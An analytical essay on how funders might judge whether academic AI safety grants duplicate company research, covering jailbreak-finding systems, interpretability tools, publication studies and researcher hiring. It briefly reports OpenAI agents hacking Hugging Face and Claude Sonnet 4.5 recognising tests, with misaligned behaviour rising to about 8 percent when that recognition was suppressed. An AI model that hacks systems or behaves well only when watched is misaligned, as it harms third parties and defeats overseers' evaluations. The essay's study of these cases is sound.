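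An academic grant could duplicate work toward one of Anthropic's public safety goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company decided in February 2026 to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, here those against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who search for jailbreaks for rewards. Anthropic finished it on 6 October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. If a university team had won a two-year grant in February 2026 to build the same thing, it would still have had 16 months left. Its work would be redundant only if other people could use Anthropic's system or learn how it works, because otherwise other developers would still need the university's version.

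Research on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret, shows why it can be useful for a second team to study the same method. After Anthropic published a paper on them, a team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on the method. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes the results. The team had expected classifiers built with the method to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Results were similarly poor when the team used it to make models forget dangerous knowledge. This work went beyond repeating Anthropic's experiments because it tested whether the method was useful, which a funder would want to know before paying for more research of the same kind.

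Here are invented numbers for what a replication is worth. A company announces a safety method, and experts think there is a 70 percent chance that it works. An independent test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. If the method passes, the chance that it works rises to

(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 95 percent.

If the method fails, the chance falls to about 21 percent. Either result could change what other developers do. A second test by the same company would change these figures less, because its researchers might repeat their own mistakes and the company may profit if the method passes.

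Outside scrutiny can matter even when a company has better information. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research lab Redwood, helped conduct an independent investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Even a careful investigation by OpenAI alone would have been less convincing.

Anthropic's fellowship program provides a recent example of complementary work. The company had introduced the J-lens, a tool for reading the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that Ayonrinde developed as a fellow. It discards some of the noisiest data and adds an improvement from a separate LessWrong post. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier tool. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris's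 Alignment Project grant could also complement company research by supplying economic theory that machine-learning teams lack.

### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, compares papers from AI companies and universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a language model to sort each into one of eight categories. For joint papers, they gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

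| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, before adjustment | 795 | 383 |
| Safety papers, adjusted for authorship | 438 | 255 |
| Generative AI papers on misinformation, adjusted | 53 | 8 |
| Generative AI papers on medical settings, adjusted | 53 | 9 |
| Generative AI papers on accuracy, adjusted | 28 | 24 |

The companies' safety research concentrated on testing and alignment, while universities did much more on ethics and bias. After adjustment, the universities had 1.7 times as many safety papers as the companies, but more than six times as many papers on misinformation. The two groups were nearly equal on accuracy, which covers problems that make a product worse, such as false statements and coding errors. Safety made up a larger share of the companies' research, at about 16 to 20 percent, compared with 12 to 14 percent for the universities. The exact shares are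 uncertain because the study's totals for generative AI are inconsistent.

These categories are far too broad for a funder to conclude that another academic grant on testing or alignment would duplicate company work. The alignment category includes both making chatbots more helpful and studying whether models deceive people. Interpretability made up 32.5 percent of the 2025 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's conference data, or roughly 420 papers, so two teams could study it for years without working on the same question. Two papers in different categories could also be near-duplicates, because the language model could assign only one category to each paper.

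The study's sampling may also make university and company research look more alike than they are. The study counted a university paper only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model" or "transformer". An economist's paper proving a theorem about controlling AI could easily have none of these terms in its title or abstract, so the study might have missed much of the theoretical research that the Alignment Project funds.

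Strauss and colleagues found little co-authorship between the companies and the universities. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports the same for AI preprints in general, with academics and company researchers writing together much less often than they would if authors mixed at random. The two groups may work on different things, or they may know little about each other's plans, which would make accidental duplication more likely.

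To find duplicates, an evaluator would have to compare individual papers. For each funded project, the evaluator could find the closest company publication and ask experts whether someone who had read one would still need to read the other. The Alignment Project is small enough for this. The evaluator might find that 20 projects share a topic with company research but only three address the same question with the same method.

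### Research that companies keep to themselves

Comparing publications misses whatever companies don't publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several reasons for holding research back. Publishing it might help competitors or foreign governments, or teach people how to defeat a safeguard. Sometimes researchers don't want to go through the process of writing a paper. Anthropic's interpretability team also posts short notes on minor results that it is unlikely to write up in full.

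The problem may have grown. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published much less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and they cite reporting that the company may have cut back for competitive reasons.

Literature reviews can miss even published work. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, none of them mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. But DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent research. The review missed some of DeepMind's relevant papers because their first author was from elsewhere, and others because their titles lacked the right keywords.

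Counts of duplicates based on papers are therefore likely to be too low. But governments and rival developers can't use a result that stays inside one company. If an academic independently finds and publishes the same result, the research duplicates some effort but still adds to public knowledge. An evaluator should ask both when the company would have obtained the result and when it would have made it available.

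### Company priorities as part of the counterfactual

Delaney and colleagues tried to predict which safety research companies would neglect by considering whether each kind would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected companies to do too little work on the interactions between AI systems, on fundamentally safer alternatives to today's training methods, and on "model organisms", which are simple models that researchers train to misbehave. By their reasoning, an academic grant on one of these topics was less likely to duplicate company research.

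They were more optimistic about AI control, which aims to make a model safe to use even if it is misaligned. They thought companies would probably adopt it if outsiders showed that it was promising. This makes publication dates harder to interpret. If a university publishes on a topic in 2027 and a company does so in 2028, the company may have planned the work all along, or it may have started because of the university's paper. In the first case the grant only made the research happen sooner, but in the second it also led to the company's work.

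Company plans can also change during a grant. Delaney and colleagues saw little reason to expect companies to do much less interpretability research, and companies do still work on it. But Nanda's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from fully reverse-engineering neural networks and toward problems more directly useful for safety. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team still does some basic science but now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so people need other ways to monitor them.

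In early 2024, a university project to explain a whole network would have overlapped with both teams' ambitions. It would overlap much less now, even if the number of interpretability papers has not changed. A funder could see this as a gap to fill, but the companies' move away from this goal also suggests that the approach may not work. Nanda and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, though they could not rule it out and did not think others should stop.

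In the comments on their post, one critic argued that scientists rarely know in advance how a breakthrough will be useful, so demanding a practical payoff within ten years drives them away from the most important questions. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. If the critic is right, academic grants for long-term theory are the least likely to duplicate company work and may matter most.

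An evaluator should record what companies are planning when the funder makes its awards, because those plans will be hard to reconstruct years later. The record can start with published goals like Anthropic's. The UK AI Security Institute could also ask the companies in the Alignment Project's coalition, in confidence, how likely they are to produce each result within two years. The answers should inform the evaluation and not the choice of grants, because otherwise a company could discourage unwelcome research by claiming to be doing it already.

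### What each side is better placed to do

Some safety research is practical only inside a company. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behavior on its existing tests seemed to have dropped to zero, but the model had also become better at recognizing tests. When Lindsey's team suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. An academic without access to the model's internals could not have done this. Companies also have more computing power and data on how people use their products, and they can attract researchers with higher pay.

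These advantages may partly explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities in Strauss and colleagues' data. But citations also reflect fame, and researchers will naturally cite the company whose model they are studying.

Academics are freer than company researchers to publish results that would embarrass a developer and to spend years on theory that isn't aimed at a product. Several experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) were concerned about the rigor and neutrality of company research. One of them, a policy manager at a nonprofit, funds student fellowships because universities offer ethical oversight and neutrality. Another suspected that the AI safety community is somewhat prejudiced against traditional academia and tends to think that little of the good research has come from it.

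Freedom to study neglected risks is an advantage only if academics use it. Strauss and colleagues looked for work on high-risk uses and harms, such as medical settings and persuasion, and found it in only 6 percent of the universities' papers, compared with 4 percent of the companies'. This may be partly because academics can't see how people use deployed models. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page now links to a dataset meant to let outsiders study how people use Claude. That should help a little, although Anthropic decides what the dataset includes.

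The case for academic grants therefore looks strongest for theory, independent checks, and research on harms that companies have little reason to publicize. It looks weakest for improvements to a product's safeguards, because the developer needs those improvements anyway and can test them much faster than academics can.

### When a company pays for the research

OpenAI's support for the Alignment Project is some evidence of what the company would not have done itself. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that labs like its own are well suited to research that needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. It wants outsiders to pursue "uncorrelated" ideas that might still matter if today's main methods fail. This is a plausible reason to fund economists and complexity theorists, but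 that explanation also reflects well on OpenAI, so an evaluator should still check the individual projects.

OpenAI wrote that its £5.6 million would not influence the Alignment Project's selection and would let the fund support more projects that had already been vetted. At the fund's average award of about £450,000, the money would cover about 12 more projects. As with Open Philanthropy's top-up in 2015, some of those teams might have found money elsewhere.

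Thinking Machines' credits are closer to the company's own needs. The company had recently released models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. The research topics it suggested in August 2026 include safeguards that survive such modification and estimates of the worst harm a model could enable after release. A company that releases open models would have reason to study both itself, so the grants may partly pay outsiders for work that its staff would otherwise have done.

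Outsiders could still do some of this work more credibly, because a university team that finds it can remove a company's safeguards in an afternoon is probably more likely than the company to publish the result. But the grants consist of credits for the company's service, and a researcher who needs more of them may hesitate to publish harsh findings. An evaluator could compare how often credit recipients and independently funded researchers report that a safeguard fails.

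### Where the researchers would otherwise be

A grant can also change who employs alignment researchers. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a nonprofit that began work in June 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution. The organization writes in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it wants to put rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with the leading companies. It will pay well above university and nonprofit norms but won't match the equity that companies offer. The grant was not a funding call, but Resolution plans to regrant a small part of the money to other alignment research.

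Resolution may hire people from companies, universities or other safety groups, and the gain to alignment depends on the mix. Here is an invented set of 50 hires:

| Previous employer | Hires | Would have done alignment research anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | 15 | 15 |
| Company teams making models more capable | 5 | 0 |
| Universities | 25 | 10 |
| Other safety nonprofits | 5 | 5 |
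| Total | 50 | 30 |

The field gains 20 researchers, not 50. If the companies fill 10 of their 15 safety vacancies with people new to alignment, the gain rises to 30. The other hires may still do better or more public research at Resolution than they would have in their old jobs, but a headcount doesn't measure that.

Coefficient Giving thinks many people now at frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and has launched Project Tailwind to fund would-be founders. It also approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Project Tailwind may draw people out of companies, while the institute could redirect academics who might never have considered a company job.

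Grants to students may train people for companies, since a doctoral student who spends three years on an alignment grant becomes a more attractive recruit. If the student joins a company's safety team, the field keeps a researcher, although some of their later work may never be published. If they join a team that makes models more capable, the grant has subsidized the training of a capabilities researcher. But the student might have gone straight to the same company without the grant, in which case the grant kept them in academic alignment research for three extra years.

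To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would need to know what job offers applicants had when they applied, and to follow the careers of both winners and those who narrowly missed funding for at least five years, including inside companies. Companies could also report how many of their departing safety researchers they replaced, and where the replacements came from. Coefficient Giving is well placed to start collecting this data, because $52 million of Resolution's grant depends partly on its success in hiring. Coefficient Giving could ask where each new employee worked before and what they would have done if Resolution had not hired them.
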